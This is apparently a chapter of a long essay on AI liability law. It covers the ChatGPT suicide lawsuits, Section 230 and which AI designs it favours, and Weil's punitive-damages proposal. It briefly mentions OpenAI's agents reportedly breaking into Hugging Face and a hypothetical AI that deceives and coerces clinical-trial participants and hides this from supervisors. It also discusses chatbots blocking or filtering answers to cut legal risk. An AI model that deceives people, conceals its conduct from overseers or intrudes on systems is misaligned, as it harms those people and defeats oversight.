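OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so a 9% failure rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide. Still, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users the company claimed in August 2025.

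The May 2026 results are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. A success rate that rises by 50% can't have started above two-thirds, but in October the company had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. The newer tests were presumably harder. OpenAI's headline figures also omit the remaining failure rate, so it is unclear how often the model still gets these cases wrong.

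The safety summaries did not seem to make the product worse for other people. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without them. This is some evidence against the claim that liability makes chatbots too cautious, at least for this safeguard. But none of these tests measures whether fewer people were hurt. That would require following users after their conversations, and deaths are rare enough that even a large effect could be hard to detect.

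### The court cases so far

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to any harm and that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The family's side replied that the company had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when ChatGPT had offered to write a suicide note, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. If the misuse defense succeeds, a developer could reduce its liability by forbidding dangerous uses in its terms instead of building software that prevents them.

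In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted the request to coordinate the California cases, which by then numbered 12. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordination judge took over. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The coordinated cases were still being organized in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

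By December there were 33 coordinated suits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The answer may matter less to engineers than either side suggests, given Shavell's point about how courts judge product design.

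None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a verdict, and no court has yet decided that ChatGPT's design was defective. If legal pressure changed the chatbot, it was because OpenAI was responding to what it expected courts might do.

### Other pressures on the companies

OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that its safety work continues "independent of any litigation". This is weak evidence that lawsuits did not prompt its changes, since a defendant has good reason not to say that a lawsuit revealed a fault in its product. The dates are more informative, because OpenAI had introduced break reminders, worked to reduce flattery and consulted more than 90 physicians before the Raines sued.

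Parental controls fit better with the theory that lawsuits lead companies to add safeguards. OpenAI didn't mention them in its August 4 post, but it promised them on the day the Raines sued and released them about a month later. OpenAI says it began building features for families earlier in the year, so the suit may have sped up the work rather than prompted it.

However, a company can still be responding to the risk of a lawsuit when it makes a change before being sued. Garcia's case had been going on for ten months when the Raines sued OpenAI, and the May 2025 ruling had shown every chatbot company that a similar claim could survive a motion to dismiss. OpenAI's lawyers could have concluded that their company was at risk too. This makes it difficult to test the theory that liability leads companies to add safeguards, because almost any safeguard added after October 2024 could count as evidence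 for it.

Government pressure increased at the same time. On August 25, the day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies. OpenAI announced age prediction the day Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee. California passed its companion-chatbot law that fall.

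OpenAI also had a commercial reason to estimate users' ages. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to allow adult content, which it could hardly do without some way of keeping minors out. But it also had commercial reasons to make its chatbot more engaging. The Decoder describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that treated "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The users who wanted GPT-4o back gave the company another reason not to make its chatbot colder.

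Meta is a rough comparison because it wasn't facing a suit like Garcia's over its chatbots in August 2025. That month, after a Reuters investigation into its internal rules, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or suicide with teenagers. So bad publicity and political attention can apparently produce similar safeguards. But Meta was already facing thousands of lawsuits over its social networks and had good reason to expect more.

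The amount of money at stake also suggests that OpenAI was not concerned only about damages. If each of the 33 coordinated suits cost it $50 million, an invented figure, the total would be $1.65 billion, or about 0.3% of the $500 billion at which investors valued the company in late 2025. The possible cost of future suits is much larger, given how many users talk to ChatGPT about suicide. But lawsuits also publicize what happened. Newspapers reported the 377 flagged messages described in the Raines' complaint, and both families testified before Congress. Lawsuits could therefore change a product partly by embarrassing the company, even if the expected damages were small.

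The Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns for safer technology, argues in *Litigation Case Study* that the Raines' case could change the industry. The dates when companies announced safeguards are consistent with that, but they are limited evidence of why the companies built them. The lawsuits may provide better evidence if they bring out internal documents about when OpenAI approved each safeguard and what its staff said about legal risk.

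### Criticism of the safeguards

Some critics welcomed the changes but thought they were overdue. Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) called OpenAI's acknowledgment encouraging but doubted its sincerity, citing the company's history of putting profit before safety. Character.AI's changes could also be called overdue, since it kept offering minors open-ended chats for a year after Garcia sued.

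A more recent case raises doubts about whether the safeguards are strong enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced parental controls and age prediction. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing his family, says ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. According to the suit, when he asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Ending such conversations is close to what the Raines had asked for eight months earlier. Mathias's father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT, and parents who see no danger are unlikely to set up parental controls.

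These are allegations, and neither one death nor the growing number of lawsuits can show how well a safeguard works across hundreds of millions of users. Many of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o, and families often sue long after the conversations took place, so the count could keep rising even if ChatGPT had become much safer.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, claiming mainly that it had misled the public about how safe its products were. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also call some of the company's guardrails easy to get around and its safety testing insufficient. A deception claim gives engineers less direction than a design-defect claim, because a company can correct a misleading promise either by improving the product or by promising less.

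## Broad immunity and the designs it favors

Lawsuits can push a company toward a safer design only if injured people can bring them. Section 230 blocks many suits against online services over harmful material that came from someone else. Congress meant it to encourage services to moderate such material. For AI models, it could have nearly the opposite effect, because the design most likely to qualify for protection is one that repeats other people's words exactly, including dangerous ones.

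### The lawsuits behind Section 230

CompuServe, an early online service, carried Rumorville, a newsletter about the media business. An outside publisher uploaded each issue, and CompuServe didn't review it first. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over statements in it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe to a bookstore, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or should have known what the book said. The court ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter said.

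Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. It published rules for users, screened posts for offensive words and let moderators delete messages. An anonymous user then accused a brokerage firm, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud on one of Prodigy's message boards, and the firm sued. The New York court in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) held that Prodigy's controls made it a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. (The firm's founder and its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

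A lawyer who read the two decisions together might well have told a client to stop moderating. The official report on the final bill named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision Congress wanted to overrule.

But Section 230 doesn't require any moderation. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its protection even after a victim tells it about a false post. The statute therefore removed the legal penalty for moderating and most of the penalty for not moderating. Services still moderate because users and advertisers dislike abuse, but they seldom have to do it to avoid damages.

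### Which AI designs would qualify

According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, a defendant seeking Section 230 protection must show that it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", that the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that the information comes from another provider.

Most chatbots easily meet the first requirement, but a model that runs entirely on someone's phone may not, because the statute's definition involves giving users access to a server. Henderson and colleagues point out that a developer could get around this by having the model make a small online request, such as checking the time. That would strengthen the company's legal position without making the model safer.

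The third requirement is much harder, and how a company meets it depends on the design.

Henderson and colleagues think a model that has only been pretrained is unlikely to qualify for Section 230 immunity in most cases, because it writes new text. One partial exception is that such a model sometimes reproduces passages from its training data, especially ones that appeared there often, which makes its output more like a search result. Another is that a user who pastes in several examples and asks for another may get back much of their own material. But no common design guarantees how much a model will copy, so the company can't know in advance which answers the statute would cover. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, and Justice Neil Gorsuch have suggested that it doesn't cover generated text at all.

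A quotes-only system has the best chance of immunity, because courts have long protected search engines that display extracts from other people's pages. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because a search for his name produced an extract in which the words "indecency with a child" came just before the title of his own, unrelated court case. The words came from another case listed next to his, and Google's software had cut out the text between them. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Google.

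Google's answer about seizures copied the list correctly, but someone who followed it could have injured the person they were trying to help. Henderson and colleagues think a court might deny immunity here because the software created the danger by changing the page's meaning. Google has a decent reply in *O'Kroley*, where the software's cuts also created a false impression. A plaintiff could answer that reversing medical advice is a much bigger change than placing two phrases too close together.

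A system that retrieves documents and summarizes them falls in between. Its best precedents concern summaries made by simpler software. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), for example, the Ninth Circuit protected a star rating that Yelp had calculated from users' reviews. But a language model, unlike an average, can introduce an accusation that appears in none of its sources. The 2023 study of AI search engines that Henderson and colleagues cite found that only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. A link to a respectable newspaper could make an invented claim more harmful, because readers are more likely to believe it.

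A court would probably have to compare a disputed summary with its sources to see which parts the model had added. If an answer combined three accurate quotations with an invented connection between them, immunity would cover only the quotations.

The German court that ruled against Google over its AI Overviews made a similar comparison under German law. According to Techdirt, the court found that the software had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision.

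### How immunity can reward the worse system

Suppose a company is choosing between two systems that answer health questions. The first only quotes web pages, some of them dangerous, and causes $10 million of harm a year. The second writes its own answers, avoids the worst material and causes $4 million of harm, but costs $1 million more to run. These invented figures illustrate how uneven protection changes the choice.

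| Legal rule | Company's cost, quotes-only | Company's cost, generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability for both | $10 million | $5 million |
| Immunity for quotes only | $0 | $5 million |
| Immunity for both | $0 | $1 million |

The second system is better for society by $5 million, so a company that pays for all the harm it causes will choose it. If only the quotes-only system is immune, the company will choose that one unless the second earns at least $5 million more. Extending immunity to both makes the safer system more competitive, but the company still has no legal reason to spend the extra $1 million.

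Henderson and colleagues give a grimmer example of the same problem. A developer might be immune when its system reproduces a web page encouraging suicide, while a developer that trains its model to avoid such material could lose its immunity and be liable for the cases its training missed. The later discussion of testing and human feedback covers more broadly how a company's corrections affect its legal position.

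Copyright law, by contrast, discourages copying. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from copyright claims, and a company whose system relies heavily on particular documents will find it harder to show fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Henderson and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". Copying more of a newspaper article improves the company's defense against the person the article defames, but weakens its defense against the newspaper. The company could pay for a license, but that favors developers with money. Paraphrasing would reduce the copyright risk, but the model could introduce errors.

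So far, these legal differences don't seem to have stopped companies from offering generated answers. Google already had a feature that quoted web pages, and strong precedents supported immunity for it, but Google still put AI-written summaries at the top of its results. OpenAI and its competitors also released chatbots without any assurance of immunity. Presumably, generated answers were worth much more to these companies than the legal protection they gave up. Immunity may affect smaller choices more, such as whether a shopping site summarizes its customers' reviews or just displays them.

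Some lawyers already advise companies on such choices. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, recommends keeping AI features close to organizing users' content and avoiding prompts, rewrites and default settings that steer outputs based on their content. A company that followed this literally might hesitate to tell its model to soften a dangerous post or add a warning. But the firm also recommends labeling AI output and documenting protections against invented claims, which could help users. Companies may not have followed this advice.

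### Court rulings since 2023

Henderson and colleagues used TikTok to illustrate how strong Section 230 was. A Pennsylvania federal court had dismissed a suit by the mother of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, one of several children who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that encouraged them to choke themselves. In August 2024 the Third Circuit reversed much of that decision in *Anderson v. TikTok*, holding that TikTok's recommendation of a video of the challenge was TikTok's own expression, even though someone else had made it.

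The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case from the previous month in which social media companies had argued that the First Amendment protects how they select and arrange posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is the company's speech under the First Amendment, it is also the company's speech under Section 230. The same reasoning would make it difficult for an AI company to call a chatbot's answer its own protected speech in one part of a case and somebody else's information in another.

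*Anderson* may not apply to every AI search tool, though. TikTok had shown Nylah the video without her asking, and the court did not decide what would happen if a user had searched for one. Other courts continue to protect recommendations. The table shows how judges have treated several kinds of software, mostly at an early stage when they had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

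| Case | What the software did | Did Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook* (2019) | Suggested users' posts to other users | Yes |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Recommended a dangerous video to a child | No |
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Improved the appearance of scam advertisements | Not enough to dismiss the case |
| *Ryan v. X* (2024) | Moderated posts with AI | Yes |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Allegedly wrote parts of scam advertisements | Not enough to dismiss the case |
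| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Showed scam advertisements to more people | Yes |

*Bouck* is the closest of these to a ruling on generated text. Scammers had advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram to push up the price of a Chinese stock before selling their own shares. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes one advertisement in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote such a group. The victims said the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the false claims without the scammers' input, but held that the resulting language was still Meta's creation.

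Chatbot makers have mostly avoided testing Section 230 in court, so Meta's failed attempt to use it here matters. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says the decision can be read to mean that the statute doesn't cover anything new that a model writes, as opposed to text it repeats verbatim. That reading would put the line roughly where Henderson and colleagues expected. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to dismiss cases in which AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content.

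On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth*, which concerned the same kind of scam. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, but he held that Section 230 protects neutral tools for distributing other people's content. Meta therefore had a stronger defense for spreading a fraudulent advertisement to more victims than for improving its wording, although wider distribution could easily do more harm.

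In June the judge dismissed the *Bouck* case anyway, because federal securities law bars many state-law claims about false statements that lead people to buy shares. The plaintiffs' argument that Meta had helped write the false statements got them past Section 230 but also brought their claims under this bar. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. Losing immunity can therefore cost a company much less than the damages a plaintiff demands.

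Congress hasn't settled whether Section 230 gives AI companies immunity for what their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that it doesn't, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, Fortune reports. Henderson and colleagues warn that excluding all AI from Section 230 might weaken the protection of other online services that depend on it, since many now use AI in their products.

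### The case for immunity

The best argument for Section 230 is that it reduces the cost of being sued. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that the law's main value is ending meritless cases as early as possible. A company that expects to win after three years of litigation may still settle, or remove a true statement, to avoid those three years. For this reason, he and Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, strongly object to the August 2026 decision that makes Meta wait until after judgment to appeal.

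The economic model supports part of this argument, since baseless claims can keep a useful product off the market without making anything safer. Early dismissal helps small firms most. Google can afford to defend a long lawsuit over one person's biography, but a startup with a history-tutoring app might drop living people from its lessons after the first letter threatening to sue.

However, a rule that ends bad cases cheaply will also end some good ones, because a judge applying it doesn't ask whether the company was careless. The advantage also depends on the rule being simple. If a court has to trace each sentence of an AI summary to its source, the parties will need documents and expert witnesses before anyone knows whether immunity applies. This is awkward for Henderson and colleagues, because attention to technical details would produce better incentives than blanket immunity or blanket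 exclusion but would give up much of the speed that makes immunity worth having.

Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, argued for a simpler rule in a 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She argued that a chatbot's output derives from other people's content, because its training text came from outside the company and it writes nothing until a user asks. On this view, a chatbot resembles a search engine that rearranges existing information, and the company shouldn't lose protection because the rearranging has become more sophisticated. Her position has some intuitive appeal when a user works hard to get a libel out of a chatbot, since the user is the one who wanted it.

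The defense is less convincing when a chatbot answers an innocent question by accusing someone of a crime it made up. A Daily Journal article, whose author's firm represents Robby Starbuck in his suit against Google, argues that the defense should fail whenever a plaintiff can prove that the false claim existed nowhere before the chatbot published it. The article also repeats law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people learn their words and patterns from others too, and nobody thinks this excuses them when they assemble those words into a libel.

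I think that objection defeats the broad version of Miers's argument,

because almost any sentence derives from earlier sentences in some sense. It leaves a narrower version standing, in which a company is protected when its model repeats a particular claim that the user or a retrieved document supplied.

### Evidence from military hospitals and small aircraft

Nobody has measured how immunity affects the safety of AI models. Two studies from other industries found that reducing liability did no measurable harm, and one found that accidents fell.

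Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019). During the period they examined, active-duty service members couldn't sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their spouses and children could. All of them could sue a civilian hospital. Some military hospitals closed during these years, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber could then test whether treatment changed more for service members, who had gained the right to sue, than for family members, who already had it.

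They estimated that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to provide some care that did little good, like the unnecessary electrocardiogram in Shavell's example. The published paper calls the evidence suggestive. Its measures of patients' health could also have missed small or delayed harms.

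The doctors in this study still had other reasons to be careful. They had professional training, supervisors who could discipline them, licenses they could lose and face-to-face contact with their patients. Even the family members' suits were against the government, so the doctors didn't personally pay the damages. The result is evidence that immunity can remove wasteful precautions in a supervised profession, but it is much weaker evidence about how immunity would affect a company with few binding safety rules and competitors releasing new models every few months.

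American production of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits, some of them over planes that were decades old. To rescue the industry, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which generally ended a manufacturer's liability once a plane was 18 years old. The aviation study, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), compares accidents among planes on either side of that age limit.

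They found that the probability of an accident fell by roughly 14% when the manufacturer's liability ended. They attribute the fall to greater care by owners and pilots, who could no longer expect to recover money from the manufacturer. Owners and pilots retired some old planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans. There was a noticeable drop in accidents that pilots could do more to prevent.

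This is a real drawback of liability that the simple accident model leaves out, because in that model only the company takes precautions, while in practice AI users can take some too. A lawyer can check whether the cases in a chatbot's draft exist, and might check more carefully if there were nobody to sue. But a person whom the chatbot falsely accuses of a crime can do almost nothing to prevent it. Congress recognized a similar difference in the 1994 act, which kept the manufacturer liable to people who weren't aboard the plane.

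The act also left manufacturers fully liable for new planes, so they still had a strong reason to design them well. Federal regulators had certified each plane's design before the first sale, and 18 years of flying had exposed many of the design's faults by the time the protection began. Few AI models stay in use for even three years. The study therefore supports limiting some users' claims over old, well-tested products, but offers little support for protecting a new model from its first day.

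### The dispute of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the leading AI companies to slow down together. Because competitors that agree to limit what they produce can violate antitrust law, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Such a waiver would let the companies talk without being accused of collusion, but people could still sue Anthropic over harm its models caused.

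OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay. But its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't currently think an antitrust waiver was necessary, and that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had supported a proposal much closer to real immunity, Illinois Senate Bill 3444. The bill would protect AI developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their models, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if the developer had published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer would be protected, so the bill would largely remove negligence liability as a reason to prevent the worst accidents. Wright was still describing it as a bill in September, and it does not appear to have become law.

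The threshold of 100 people could also give developers a reason not to add a safeguard, although they would have other reasons to want fewer casualties. If a safeguard reduced the number of people injured in an accident from 150 to 80, the company would lose the bill's protection from liability for that accident.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the companies as though they had asked for something like the Illinois bill. According to Wright, he told a House committee on September 15 that holding developers liable for their products was the surest way to make AI safe. Six days later, he said the companies were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). That misdescribes Amodei's request, unless Bessent meant only antitrust liability.

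David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, distinguished between two kinds of protection for AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he said the companies didn't need an antitrust waiver, because each could simply decide to slow down. He also said they should stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. Under such a process, a company that satisfied a regulator would no longer have to answer to a jury. Sacks thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

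That confidence is more justified for one of Bessent's two examples of AI risk than for the other. He held OpenAI's management responsible when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Liability is well suited to a case like that, because the victim and the developer are known and the developer could pay the damages. It would be of little use for his other example, human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

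## Broad liability and the safeguards it produces

If immunity gives AI developers too little reason to prevent harm, the law could instead make them pay for all the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would go further and charge developers for the risk of catastrophes whose victims no court could compensate afterwards. But a company facing a large legal bill looks for the cheapest way to reduce it, which may be to make its product less useful rather than safer.

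### Charging for near misses

A developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent it. Weil (2024) proposes two remedies for this "judgment-proof problem" in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

Weil's first remedy is strict liability. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* argues that they could also apply it to training and deploying unpredictable AI systems. Under negligence, by contrast, a victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count.

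His second remedy is punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophic. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and conceals this from its supervisors. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk had an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

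These awards far exceed what the participants lost. They are meant to make the developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because afterward there may be no court to order payment and no company to pay. A developer that expected such awards would, in theory, weigh that risk before releasing the system.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

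S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and C_T is all the compensable harm the company could expect to cause. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each participant accounts for a hundredth of the compensable harm, which gives $20 million per participant.

The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved this kind of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average across all compensable harms. The trial participants would get large awards because a developer that prevented this sort of deception would probably have a safer system in general. Someone whom a chatbot misquoted would get little or nothing extra, since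 more accurate quotation would not help prevent a catastrophe. Weil's rule is therefore more targeted than the size of the damages suggests, because it gives developers the most incentive to adopt the safeguards that most reduce catastrophic risk.

The formula uses the harm a company could expect to cause, which may be much less than the harm it did cause. Suppose the developer had only a 10% chance of an accident like the one in the trial. Its expected compensable harm was then $1 million, so the formula gives each participant $200 million, for a total of $20 billion. The total has to be that large for the developer's expected payment, before any accident, to be $2 billion. Weil's simpler example, with a total of $2 billion, gets the incentive right only if an accident of this kind was certain. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be, and if they are rare enough, the company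 can't pay the awards either.

Insurance could raise the amount a company can pay. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that policies currently cover at most around $10 billion. A company that proved it could insure itself for $100 billion would face punitive damages only for risks above that amount. He also wants legislatures to require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money themselves, couldn't release its model. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil was due to present the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages there in February 2026.

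### Objections to Weil's proposal

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The Constitution also limits the size of these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. Each participant in Weil's example would receive 200 times their compensatory damages. At nine times, the total would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion he wants the developer to pay.

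Some precedent supports Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times as large as the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, whereas Weil's rule would also apply to careful companies. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it couldn't override the constitutional limit on punitive damages.

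A second objection is that nobody knows how to estimate the 0.2%. If the jury chose 0.02% instead, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Weil replies that any regulator deciding how strict to be also has to guess the size of the risk, before the system has failed in an informative way. He adds in the interview that inaccurate juries are acceptable as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because a developer responds to the average award it expects.

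This addresses the worry about random errors, but it doesn't help if juries share a bias, which seems quite possible just after a frightening accident. In the earlier example of a developer choosing its safety budget, making the developer pay either ten times the harm or a tenth of it raises the total cost to society from $19 million to about $34 million.

The most serious objection for supporters, which Weil accepts, is that a developer could find it cheaper to prevent the near misses than to prevent the catastrophe. For example, it might train a model never to deceive patients in a clinical trial but leave it just as likely to deceive people in other situations. Weil's formula offers some protection, because a company that reduces the number of small accidents still owes the full amount for the catastrophic risk. But if the company eliminates small accidents altogether, there is no plaintiff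 to collect damages, and the law will have encouraged the company to remove the warnings while the danger remains.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence as the main rule. He argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence takes better account of the benefits an AI model brings to people other than its developer. Weil answers that governments should subsidize those benefits directly instead of excusing companies from paying for harm.

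Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that victims may struggle to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan would let a case reach the jury without further proof whenever a model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong by a person. The patients in the clinical trial could use this rule, which would give them much of what Weil wants from strict liability, but a patient harmed by a subtle error in a dose calculation might not be able to use it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had earlier argued for giving tort law a smaller role. Weil describes it as treating tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

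Legislative proposals have so far adopted strict liability but don't cover near misses. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group concerned with extreme risks, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, including events that kill at least 100 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would do almost the reverse, protecting developers from liability at the same number of deaths. A court applying the model bill wouldn't have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, but the bill wouldn't apply to an accident that killed three people and could have killed thousands.

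BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) describes a New York bill that lacks that threshold and would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the models. Weil supports a milder Rhode Island bill. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, it would exempt a developer whose system met the standard of care that applies to a person doing the same task.

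### The cheapest way to stay out of court

Weil prefers liability to detailed rules partly because developers have an advantage in knowledge. But a company can also use what it knows to reduce its legal bill in ways that make its product worse.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about people, of which 9,900 are accurate. Each accurate answer is worth $6 to the user, and the company collects $1 of that through subscriptions or advertising. The other 100 are false, and each does $200 of harm, which the company has to pay in damages. The company earns $9,900 and pays $20,000, so it loses $10,100 by answering. It can avoid the loss by blocking the topic. But society would gain $39,400 from the answers, because the accurate ones are worth $59,400 and the false ones do $20,000 of harm.

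With these numbers, the company will answer only if fewer than about 0.5% of its answers are false, although answering benefits society as long as fewer than about 2.9% are. Setting damages equal to the harm doesn't solve this, because the company still receives only a sixth of the benefit. If it could collect $3 for each accurate answer, it would make a $9,700 profit and keep answering. The problem is therefore likely to be worst for free products.

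Most companies have options besides answering everything and blocking the topic. Suppose that all 100 false answers and 2,000 of the accurate ones say something unfavorable about the person. For $100, the company can install a filter that removes every unfavorable answer. For $3,000, it can check the facts and stop 90 of the 100 false answers. It can also add a free disclaimer, which in this example readers ignore but courts treat as a complete defense.

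| What the company does | Company's gain or loss | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | −$10,100 | $39,400 |
| Blocks the topic | $0 | $0 |
| Removes unfavorable answers | $7,800 | $47,300 |
| Checks the facts | $4,900 | $54,400 |
| Adds the disclaimer | $9,900 | $39,400 |

Checking the facts is best for society, but the company earns more by removing criticism and the most by adding a disclaimer. The disclaimer has the same effect as immunity, because the harm continues unchanged and the company no longer pays for it.

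Replacing strict liability with negligence would help only a little. A court would probably expect the company to check facts, because spending $3,000 prevents $18,000 of harm. If it did, it would owe nothing for the ten remaining errors and would make $6,900, which is still less than the $7,800 it makes by removing criticism. Neither rule charges the company for the 2,000 true answers that users no longer see.

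The large difference in cost between the two safeguards is realistic. Henderson and colleagues point out that software can detect a negative tone far more easily than it can determine whether a statement is true. A program can judge tone from the sentence alone, but to check an accusation it needs reliable sources, a way to tell apart people with the same name, and a rule for claims that the sources neither confirm nor contradict. A tone filter also lets through false statements that sound neutral, such as a claim that a working doctor has retired.

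Praise can also harm people. Someone choosing a contractor may care more about a true report of fraud than about five pleasant reviews, so assuming that every accurate answer is worth $6 probably makes the tone filter look better than it is.

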